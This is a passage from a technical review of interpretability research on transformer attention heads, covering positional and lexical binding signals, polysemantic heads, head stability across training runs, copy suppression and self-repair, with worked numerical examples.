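In the last row, "pie" is also the right answer to the second prompt, so the saved vector might contain the answer rather than a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed Ann's food in the second prompt to "cod", which doesn't appear in the first. If the vector contained the answer, the model should now output "cod". It didn't, as expected if the vector points to a word that the first prompt lacks. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model did output "cod". The model can therefore output a word that isn't in the text, so the earlier vector holds a pointer.

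They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran all ten tasks on only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. On the other seven models they ran two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians and their instruments. The results were much the same in all the models, and also when each clause had a randomly chosen wording.

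These experiments don't identify any heads. Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream at the last token, which contains the combined output of every earlier head and MLP at that token. Their closest test of the heads was to block attention between particular words across several layers. When they stopped the last token from attending to the word in the question that identifies the fact ("medicine" in "Which box is the medicine in?"), accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. When they also blocked its attention to the next word, accuracy fell to 8%. Some heads in those layers must carry the signals from the question to the end of the prompt, but nobody knows whether each signal has its own heads.

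The study also suggests why Prakash and colleagues found only a positional signal. Their lists put the object first in each clause, and with this order models tend to rely on the reflexive signal as well as the positional one. But in each of their tests, the prompt that received the patch lacked the object a pointer would have led to, and the experiment with "cod" shows that a pointer has no effect in that case. The tests could therefore have missed a reflexive signal in Llama-7B even if the model was using one.

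### Why models lose facts in the middle of a list

The positional signal works well throughout a list of three clauses. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the list to 20, the signal remained strong for the first and last clauses but became unreliable in between. In the middle of the list, it explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the answers that matched none of the three signals came from clauses near the one the positional signal indicated, so the signal still gave the model an approximate position.

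The blurring seems to begin in how models represent position. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read a clause's place in the list from the model's internal vectors. The classifiers could easily identify the first and last clauses, but the vectors for the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list.

In the middle, models rely more on the other two signals. Which they use depends on where the answer comes in its clause. If the answer comes first, as in "Who loves pie?", they mostly use the reflexive signal. If it comes last, they mostly use the lexical one, and if it is between two other items, they use both.

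Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised all this in a formula for the score of the candidate answer in clause $i$:

$$\text{score}_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}(i \mid P, \sigma_P^2) + w_L\,[i = L] + w_R\,[i = R]$$

$P$, $L$ and $R$ are the clauses indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive signals, respectively. The first term is a bell curve centred on clause $P$, so neighbouring clauses also gain some score. Its width, $\sigma_P$, depends on $P$ and is greatest in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 for the clause its signal indicates and 0 for the others, so the lexical and reflexive signals each raise the score of only one clause. Their weights, $w_L$ and $w_R$, also vary with the clause.

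To fit the formula, they patched Gemma 2 2B 150 times for each of the 8,000 combinations of $P$, $L$ and $R$ in a list of 20, and averaged the probabilities. They fitted the weights and widths on 70% of the combinations and tested the formula on combinations not used for fitting. The table gives the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 means identical.

| Signals in the formula | Answer first in clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
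|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| None (all clauses equally likely) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula matches the model's probabilities very closely, with an average score of 0.95. That score doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers, or that the model is right 95% of the time. Averaging over 150 runs also removes differences between particular names and foods.

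Gur-Arieh and colleagues contrast the 0.95 with an average of 0.44 for position alone, which they call the prevailing view. The contrast is a little unfair, because this position-only version puts all its probability on a single clause and so does worse than treating all clauses as equally likely. A blurred version of position alone averages about 0.76. The other signals still improve the fit considerably, but much of the gain comes from allowing for the fact that the model tracks position imprecisely.

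When the signals point to different clauses, they compete, and their effects do not simply add up. In one set of experiments, the positional signal indicated clause 6 and the reflexive signal clause 14, while the researchers moved the lexical signal along the list. The scores had a broad hump around clause 6 and sharp peaks at the clauses that the other two signals indicated. When the lexical signal came close to clause 6, its peak grew and the positional hump shrank. The reflexive signal suppressed the lexical signal when it came close to clause 14, but the lexical signal did not affect the other two when it was far from both clauses.

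When the positional signal agreed with the stronger of the lexical and reflexive signals, the model consistently gave the answer they indicated. When the word that the lexical or reflexive signal pointed to wasn't in the prompt, the model used only the positional signal, and its answers scattered around the clause it indicated.

Conflicts this sharp are artificial. Every name and food appeared only once in the researchers' prompts, so the three signals would have agreed without patching. A text that mentions two people called Ann could plausibly make them conflict, but the researchers didn't test this. For ordinary prompts, the more relevant danger is that the precise signals become too weak to correct an inexact position.

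A made-up example illustrates the problem. Suppose the right answer is in clause 10 of 20, and the positional signal adds 1.0 to its score, 0.9 to the scores of clauses 9 and 11, and 0.6 to those of clauses 8 and 12. The lexical signal adds something to clause 10 only. If we ignore the other clauses, the softmax gives these probabilities:

| Lexical signal adds | Right answer | Clause 9 or 11 (each) | Clause 8 or 12 (each) |
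|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The right answer has the highest score in every row. But as the lexical signal weakens, a model that samples its answers will more often give one that belongs to a neighbouring clause, and repeated runs will produce different answers. In the last row, a small disturbance could make one of these wrong answers the most probable.

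Long texts seem to weaken the lexical signal in this way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler such as "this is a known fact" between the clauses, up to 500 tokens at a time. Gemma 2 2B still used the same three signals when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical signal declined and the model relied slightly more on position, although the positional signal was also becoming less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

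They suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long text less reliably than information from the beginning or end. It is a good candidate because it accounts for both where the errors occur and why they tend to involve neighbouring facts. However, the experiments with filler used one small model and one task, and the filler deliberately contained nothing that needed tracking. Real documents contain many other names and facts, which might interfere with the signals in different ways. Size may also help, since the positional signal was stronger in larger models in the Qwen family.

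### Relations between sentences

Relations such as cause and contrast also connect sentences. A reader expects "Bob is hungry, so" to lead to him eating and "Bob is hungry, but" to lead to an obstacle. Heads that track these discourse relations would help explain how a model keeps an argument coherent, but the evidence for such heads is much weaker than for heads that handle coreference or binding.

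The first studies again relied on attention weights. *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Huber and Carenini, 2022) converted the attention of each head in BERT and in the encoder of BART, a related model, into a tree of relations covering a whole document. It compared these trees with ones linguists drew for newspaper articles. BERT's best head got 45.3% of the links between clauses right, compared with 40.4% for linking each clause to its neighbour and 71.2% for a parser trained on the task.

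The best head scored 35.7% at grouping clauses into larger units, compared with 9.3% for a simple branching tree. But a BERT with random weights scored 25.5%, which means much of that advantage did not come from what the model learned. Mostly the same heads scored well after further training on tasks such as judging film reviews.

In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on language models' attention weights to identify the relation between two passages. They tested 23 models on texts in 13 languages. With Llama 3 3B, the classifier chose the right relation from 17 types 49.1% of the time, slightly better than a specialised system at 47.9%, and larger models did better. The middle layers were the most informative. But the classifiers combined all the heads in a layer or model, so the results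 can't identify a discourse head or show that the model uses the information.

The best causal evidence comes from Miao and Kan's *Discursive Circuits* (2025). They gave GPT-2 medium two possible endings, such as "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", followed by "Bob is hungry so" or "Bob is hungry but". They used a fast approximation of activation patching to find which connections between heads and MLPs carry the difference between "so" and "but". On average across 13 relations, about 200 connections restored around 90% of the model's preference for the right ending. The circuit that GPT-2 uses to choose between names restored only about 50%, so following a discourse relation takes more than finding and copying a name.

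Miao and Kan had to fine-tune GPT-2 on this task, so the original model may not use the same connections. Even after fine-tuning, the model was right only about 80% of the time. Their circuits consist of many links between heads and MLPs, and no single head stands out. Connections in the lower layers seem to deal with word meanings and coreference, and those in the upper layers with the relation itself. If that is correct, a model could misread the relation between two sentences because an earlier head linked a pronoun to the wrong person.

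## Heads with several jobs, and heads that differ between training runs

Names such as "agreement head" and "name mover head" come from experiments on one kind of sentence, so they can leave out much of what a head does. L13H7 in Pythia-1b, for example, needs only one of its 256 dimensions for agreement, so the others could serve other functions. Researchers call a head polysemantic if it performs several unrelated functions. Kadem and Zheng point out that ablating such a head disrupts all of its functions at once.

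### How common polysemantic heads are

A head labelled for one job may also do others. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, described heads that continue a series, for example by attending to "Monday" and raising the score of "Tuesday". They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They then measured how much worse Pythia-1.4b's predictions on ordinary text became without the direct contribution of its strongest such head, L12H0. Continuing a series accounted for only 38% of the head's benefit. The head also helped to write acronyms (such as the "MT" in "MTM" after "Microsoft Test Manager"), copied earlier words, and favoured numbers larger than one already in the text. About 29% of the benefit fitted none of these categories.

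Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to estimate how many heads in GPT-2 small have several jobs. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a layer's output into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. The researchers inspected the ten features most closely associated with each of the model's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two jobs.

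They checked one head, L10H2, without using the autoencoder. It seemed both to copy digits from earlier in a text and to complete web links. Ablating it harmed each task more than ablating any other head in its layer. The 90% figure is much less certain, because it depends on a person's judgement of which features are related.

Heads with the same label can also respond differently to the same change in the text. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. L5H5 needs only one token to match earlier text, while L5H1 mostly needs two or more. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the second-last matching token with a random one, L5H1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but L5H5's was still 0.43.

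### A line-width head that also joins years and words

The clearest example of a polysemantic head comes from Claude Haiku 3.5. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. An early-layer head involved in this helps to work out how wide the current line is. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to look at the same head across ordinary text and found that it also does two other things.

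| Function | Example | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring line width | Two line breaks in a row of text | The later line break | The earlier line break |
| Joining split years | 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776" | "776" | "1" |
| Joining split words | "interpretability", received as "interpret" and "ability" | "ability" | "interpret" |

These could still be one function mathematically, if all three produced similar queries, keys and outputs. To check, Luger and colleagues collected these vectors for the pairs of tokens that produced the head's largest outputs. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three functions formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. The researchers had sorted the pairs into functions by simple rules about the tokens, and the analysis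 did not use those labels.

They are "fairly confident" that the head is polysemantic, and the three functions cover most of the examples they looked at. But they treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect the head's attention. A stronger test, which nobody has done yet, would replace the head with three new heads, one for each function, and check that together they reproduce its output.

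Even the part of the description about years was incomplete. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in two, and individual examples suggested that the head handles them all. But when the researchers swapped different years into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

### An answer-selection head with a broader function

Anthropic's researchers first described another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 as selecting the answer to a multiple-choice question, but none of the texts that activate it most strongly are multiple-choice questions. This time the principal component analysis produced one continuous cloud, with no sign of separate functions.

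Luger and colleagues turned to a more detailed method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues' (2025) *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. It breaks an attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending word and one at the word it attends to. In a multiple-choice question, a feature for "about to give an answer" matches a feature for "correct answer", and the head copies the answer's label. In a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, the features differed but the pattern was similar. The head matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce such content, and copied it.

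These could be many functions that happen to resemble each other. To test this, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and found that the features closest to it were other kinds of relevant content. Those features had almost nothing in common with the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream, so the key matrix makes them similar, as we would expect if the head treats them alike. The same test on the line-width head gave the opposite result, with the features closest to a feature for years all being about years.

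Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what it is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on new text. If they are right, the 90% estimate for GPT-2 small may be too high, since features that look unrelated to a person can be equivalent for a head. But looking at only ten features per head could miss some functions.

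*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports a similar case in translation models, where a few heads improve accuracy on several linguistic relations and language pairs when forced to attend almost entirely to the relevant word. The paper suggests that these heads' outputs share some component across the tasks.

A function might also have no head of its own. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences whose correct computation the researchers could work out in advance. Some heads specialised, some worked together on one part of the computation, and some contributed to several parts. A single head could look meaningless even though the heads together did exactly what the theory predicted. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*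 (2025) presents evidence that heads also share functions in language models, including features to which several heads contribute. Luger and colleagues also suspect this, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

### Can two functions of one head interfere?

A head with two functions can perform both in the same sentence without conflict, because it computes its attention separately at each position. For example, in a line that contains "1776" and "interpretability", the line-width head performs one function at "776" and the other at "ability". The functions can compete for attention only if both are relevant at the same position.

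Gould and colleagues give a possible case. After "the First Limited Corporation", a model might continue the series with "Second" or write the acronym "FLC", and the attention head L12H0 helps with both tasks. They did not test what the head does with this prompt.

Any interference would probably begin with the attention weights. Suppose a word needed for one function has an attention score of 3 and five other words score 0. The softmax gives the first word a weight of 0.80. If one of the other words also scores 3 because a second function needs it, each of the two gets only 0.45, and the head would perform each function at little more than half strength.

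The outputs need not get mixed up in the same way. Luger and colleagues point out that a head writes a vector with many dimensions, so it can write the results of different functions in different directions that later components can tell apart. A single MLP neuron can't do this because it always writes along the same direction. However, their analysis covered attention between only two words at a time, so it could not detect competition between words.

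Some heads have opposite effects in different prompts. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2B prompts that contained a wrong capital city and then asked for the capital. One version stated the wrong answer in a single sentence, and the other supported it with a persuasive paragraph. The table shows how removing each of four influential heads changed the probability of the wrong answer.

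| Head removed | Single sentence | Persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

All four heads helped the model avoid the wrong answer when the prompt used a single sentence, but L9H3 and L13H5 helped it give that answer when the prompt used a paragraph. Li and colleagues conclude that a head can help the model use both what it has memorised and what the prompt states. But the experiment measures each head's net effect in each prompt, so it doesn't show two functions competing within one prompt. Later components may also have responded differently to the head's removal.

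Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found a smaller reversal in Pythia-410m. Head L11H4 works against the right answer in prompts where the model has to infer a numerical rule from examples, but slightly supports it in prompts where the task is to give antonyms.

Gurnee and colleagues may have come closer to finding a real conflict between two jobs of the same head. They report "visual illusions" that disrupt Claude's counting of characters. If the characters involved trigger a second function of a counting head, that function would be interfering with the counting. But the characters could also disrupt the counting without triggering a second function, for instance by drawing attention away from the last line break.

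Interference within a single head is a plausible but unproven cause of inconsistent answers. Direct evidence would require a prompt in which two known functions of a head compete at one position, and an intervention that weakens one function and restores the other. None of these studies includes such a test.

### Retraining the same model from different random starts

Even a complete description of a head may apply to only one trained model. The leading agreement head in Pythia-1b changed during a single training run, and separate runs start with different random parameters. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,200 GPT-style models to measure how much heads differ between runs (*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*).

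They used 26 set-ups. Twenty-four were the possible combinations of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and two training algorithms. They trained each of these 50 times. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they trained five times each.

To measure a head's stability, they recorded its attention weights on 100 prompts. They compared these with the weights of every head in the same layer of another copy, using cosine similarity, and averaged the result over the prompts. They kept the score of the best match and repeated the process for all the other copies. The head's stability is the average of these best scores:

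$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{\text{other copies}} \; \max_{h'} \; \Big( \text{average over prompts of } \cos(A_h, A_{h'}) \Big)$$

$N$ is the number of copies, and $A_h$ and $A_{h'}$ are the attention weights of the two heads on a prompt. A score of 1 means every other copy has a head in that layer with the same attention pattern.

In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose. The least stable layer was around the middle in all the models with 8 or 12 layers, and the difference between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly.

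A score of 0.70 may sound high, but cosine similarity is generous here. Suppose two heads each put 0.57 of their attention on the first token, which is the average share in GPT-2 small, and the remaining 0.43 on different words. Their similarity is

$$\frac{0.57^2}{0.57^2 + 0.43^2} = 0.64$$

even though they agree about nothing except the first token. The high scores in the early layers also need some care. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than those in the middle do, which makes a good match easier to find. So part of the dip in the middle may reflect how varied the heads are there, not how unreliable training is.

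Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. The researchers made the shorter prompts by cutting the longer ones short, so the subject matter didn't cause the difference. A head has few places to attend in a five-word prompt, so two heads have fewer opportunities to differ. The experiment doesn't show whether stability keeps falling beyond 50 words, though many real prompts are much longer.

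Layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues compared Adam, a standard training algorithm, with AdamW, a version that adds weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step. Weight decay made the models with 8 or 12 layers and all those without MLPs clearly more stable, but helped the shallower models with MLPs only slightly. Predictions remained about equally good. The 0.70 comes from a model trained without weight decay, so it probably understates the stability of the many current models that use it.

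They also ablated heads to see whether the unstable ones matter. In later layers, less stable heads tended to be more important to the model's predictions, but the correlations were small and noisy. If such heads do matter, two copies of a model could be equally accurate and still react differently to a change in wording, though Bali and colleagues did not test this.

### Similar attention does not guarantee similar function

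The stability score compares only where heads attend, not what they copy, so two heads with different functions could match perfectly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) likewise distinguishes finding an attention pattern in many models from finding the same circuit in them.

Wang showed that the effect of L11H4 depends heavily on the information it copies. Wang kept the head's attention weights fixed but shuffled the value vectors, which carry that information, between words. This removed 82% of the head's direct contribution against the right answer in one rule-following task and 52% in another.

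Different attention patterns don't prove that the functions differ. Wen and colleagues' transformers solved the same bracket task with very different patterns, and two heads in one model may split work that a single head does in another. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable across copies than the heads that write to it. They measured similarity differently for the stream and the heads, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that models can reach similar internal states in different ways.

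Tests of function give mixed results too. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that induction heads, successor heads and duplicate-token heads recur in several language models. But it cites work in which two models with different random starts learned qualitatively different circuits for the same arithmetic task. Researchers can therefore reasonably expect a new model to have some heads that copy names or continue series, but they have to locate and test them in each model.

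## How heads add up, oppose each other and stand in for each other

Many heads affect the same scores, so knowing what one head does is not enough to predict a model's answer. Some heads raise the scores of different words, and some change what they do when another head is weakened or removed.

### Why size matters more than numbers

Because heads and MLPs all add to the residual stream, a token's logit is a sum of their contributions, divided by a scaling factor $\sigma$ that depends on the size of the stream:

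$$\text{logit} = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_c d_c$$

Here $d_c$ is the amount that component $c$ writes in the token's favour. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call the result of this contribution the component's direct effect, and note that direct effects add up as long as $\sigma$ stays the same.

The number of heads that favour a word therefore makes no difference in itself. In this invented example, four heads affect the verb after "The keys to the cabinet":

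| Head | Adds to "are" | Adds to "is" | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | −0.4 | +2.4 |
| B | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1.1 | +0.8 |

Three of the four heads favour "is", but "are" wins because head A has a larger effect than the other three combined. If these are the only possible words and nothing else affects them, the probability of "are" is

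$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8}} = 0.69$$

Suppose a change in the prompt halves head A's output. The logit difference becomes 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, the probability of "are" falls to 0.40, and "is" becomes the more probable verb. The outputs of heads B, C and D have not changed, so a model can switch to a wrong answer without any head starting to promote it.

The logit difference also determines how often repeated runs disagree. If the software samples "are" with probability $p$, two runs produce different verbs with probability $2p(1-p)$.

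| Strength of head A | Logit difference | Probability of "are" | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 3.2 | 0.96 | 8% |
| Normal | 0.8 | 0.69 | 43% |
| Two thirds | 0.0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Half | −0.4 | 0.40 | 48% |

At temperature zero, the model would always write "are" in the first two rows and "is" in the last, which would hide how close the scores are.

Repeated runs can reveal a near-tie but not its cause. A difference of 0.8 could also come from one head that adds 10.4 and others that together subtract 9.6. The probabilities would be the same, but weakening the first head by 8% would then change the answer.

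### Where the simple sum fails

Weakening head A can also change what later components contribute, because their input includes its output. The example leaves this out and assumes that the other heads stay the same.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found such reactions in models running normally. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of the seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other, but layers further apart did not. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2.

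To test whether a layer was reacting to the one before it, they changed the size of the earlier layer's output. Doubling that output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often turned the opposition into support, especially in early layers.

The cancellation is selective. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how the next layer responds to small changes in each direction of the residual stream. In the directions where the earlier layer wrote most strongly, the responses clustered around −1, which removes the change, and 0.5, which enlarges it by half. They suggest that one layer adds several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

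If head A were in an early layer, halving its output might therefore change the final difference by less than 1.2, because the next layer could have less to cancel. MLPs seem to do most of the cancelling, while the outputs of different attention layers tend to reinforce each other, so the effect is not evidence of widespread conflict between heads. GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on individual heads, doesn't show the effect.

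Whether a head helps or interferes can also depend on which other heads are active. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of every head in four Llama 3 models by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1, and trained the gates to make the right answers as probable as possible. They trained the gates twice, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close. A head helps if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and interferes if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. The table gives the range across the four models when they repeated the procedure ten times.

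| Task | Helped in all ten | Helped at least once | Interfered in all ten | Interfered at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

More than half the heads interfered with the grammar tasks in at least one repeat, but almost none did in every repeat. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do a task, and that a head's role depends on the set it is working with. Some of the variation may come from how the gates were trained, since many combinations could work about equally well. Even so, the results give little reason to expect a fixed group of heads that always causes errors. They also support Kadem and Zheng's warning that tests of a head's importance often wrongly assume that removing it has the same effect whichever other heads are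 present.

### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads consistently lower the score of the right answer on a particular task. When GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", heads L10H7 and L11H10 attend to "Mary" and lower that name's score. *Interpretability in the Wild* calls them negative name mover heads and speculates that they help the model "hedge", since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

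In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a more general explanation by studying L10H7 on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. This prediction shapes the head's query, so the head attends to "love" in the text. It then lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

The head is therefore triggered when earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text. McDougall and colleagues checked this account against the head's matrices. In 96% of cases, a query for a predicted token matched the key for the same token better than any other key. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most.

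They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Each $D$ measures how far the model's output probabilities move from their normal values. $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the change when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the change when the head's average output replaces its direct effect. The result was 76.9%. This strongly supports the account because it covers ordinary text rather than a single task, although McDougall and colleagues can't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

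A head that lowers the right name's score can still improve the model, because training rewards accurate probabilities. The penalty for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose copying a word is right in 80% of similar sentences and there is only one alternative.

| Probability of the copied word | Penalty when copying is right | Penalty when copying is wrong | Average penalty |
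|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |

A suppression head could move the model from the first row to the second by subtracting 3.2 from the copied word's logit. That would improve the model's calibration, which is how well its probabilities match how often it is right. The copied word would remain the most probable, as "Mary" usually does in GPT-2. But a model that samples its answers would be less consistent, because it would write the alternative once in five runs instead of once in a hundred.

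McDougall and colleagues measured how each head affects GPT-2's overconfidence. Most heads increase it, while L10H7 stands out for reducing it. They don't know whether training produced the head for this reason. It may instead have formed to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, with better calibration as a side effect.

On either explanation, opposition between heads is not in itself a fault, but it works against the correct answer when the copied word is right. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* that strengthening such heads can suppress true statements as well as false ones. It is unclear how common these heads are. McDougall and colleagues found two heads with similar matching behaviour in GPT-2 medium, but only weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models.

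### Backup heads and self-repair

Copy suppression also helps to explain why GPT-2 lost so little of its preference for the right name when researchers removed its three main name mover heads. Without them, earlier layers no longer promote "Mary" as strongly, so the suppression heads have less to suppress. Backup name mover heads respond as well, but in a different way:

| Type of head | While the name mover heads are working | After their removal |
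|---|---|---|
| Suppression heads | Attend to "Mary" and lower her score | Attend to her less and lower her score less |
| Backup heads | Attend less to "Mary" | Attend to her more and raise her score |

McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two suppression heads. They are less sure what triggers the backup heads. Most backup heads seem to depend little on the part of the name mover heads' output that directly promotes "Mary".

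McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger, 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a player is known for. When they removed one of the middle attention layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed much more than before. Later MLPs that had been lowering the most probable word's score also lowered it less.

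Some researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

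$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has then compensated for the remaining 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Measuring the head's contribution by ablation would give 0.2, less than half of what it was adding.

Part of this repair comes from the scaling factor alone. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides the remaining contributions by a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda give this formula for the effect, where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal:

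$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the right token's logit was 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Scaling has restored most of the 0.5 without any other component reacting. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that scaling accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. But scaling also raises the logits of competing tokens. If a wrong token had a logit of 13, it would gain 0.26, so the gap between the two tokens would shrink by 0.47 instead of 0.50. This is another reason to measure the logit difference instead of one token's logit.

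Some self-repair comes from a small number of MLP neurons that partly erase what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and these neurons respond by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Nothing has taken over the head's job in this case, so 0.3 is a fair measure of its net contribution, though it understates the 1.0 that the head itself was writing.

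Researchers cannot correct ablation results for self-repair by a fixed amount. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the removed head, so the model did better without that head. The neurons involved also changed with the prompt. However, self-repair is usually incomplete, so ablation can still identify the most important heads.

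It is less clear whether self-repair makes models more reliable in normal use, when nobody is removing heads. Rushing and Nanda warn that some of it may be a side effect of putting the model into a state it would never reach on real text. They also discuss the possibility that several heads can perform the same task, and that later heads do so if it still needs doing. When they gave GPT-2's backup heads the residual stream that the name mover heads normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names, which supports this idea.

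If this explanation is correct, backup heads might partly compensate when an unusual prompt weakens the main ones. They don't always do so, since amplifying heads that were too weak corrected errors in the studies of grammar and of objects in boxes. Rushing and Nanda also have the impression that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token have no backup.

### Heads that contribute almost nothing

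Some heads take no part in a given conflict. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, studied 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, they identified heads that seemed inactive and set their outputs to zero. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of the original.

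The size of a head's output compared with those of other heads in the same layer was the best guide to whether the head was inactive. Attention weights alone were less reliable. Many inactive heads attend mostly to the first token, whose value vector is often close to zero, but an inactive head can also spread its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors. Looking only for attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads.

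These heads may still be useful on other inputs, because this method chose a new set for each input, whereas Voita and colleagues removed heads from translation models permanently. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite earlier work on a head that made no difference on Wikipedia text but did on computer code. This fits Clark and colleagues' suggestion that BERT's grammatical heads switch off when their function doesn't apply.

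Stable accuracy doesn't prove that the heads had no effect. If switching them off corrected as many answers as it made wrong, accuracy would stay the same. A head with a small output could also determine the answer when two options are almost tied.

### Do heads compete or cooperate?

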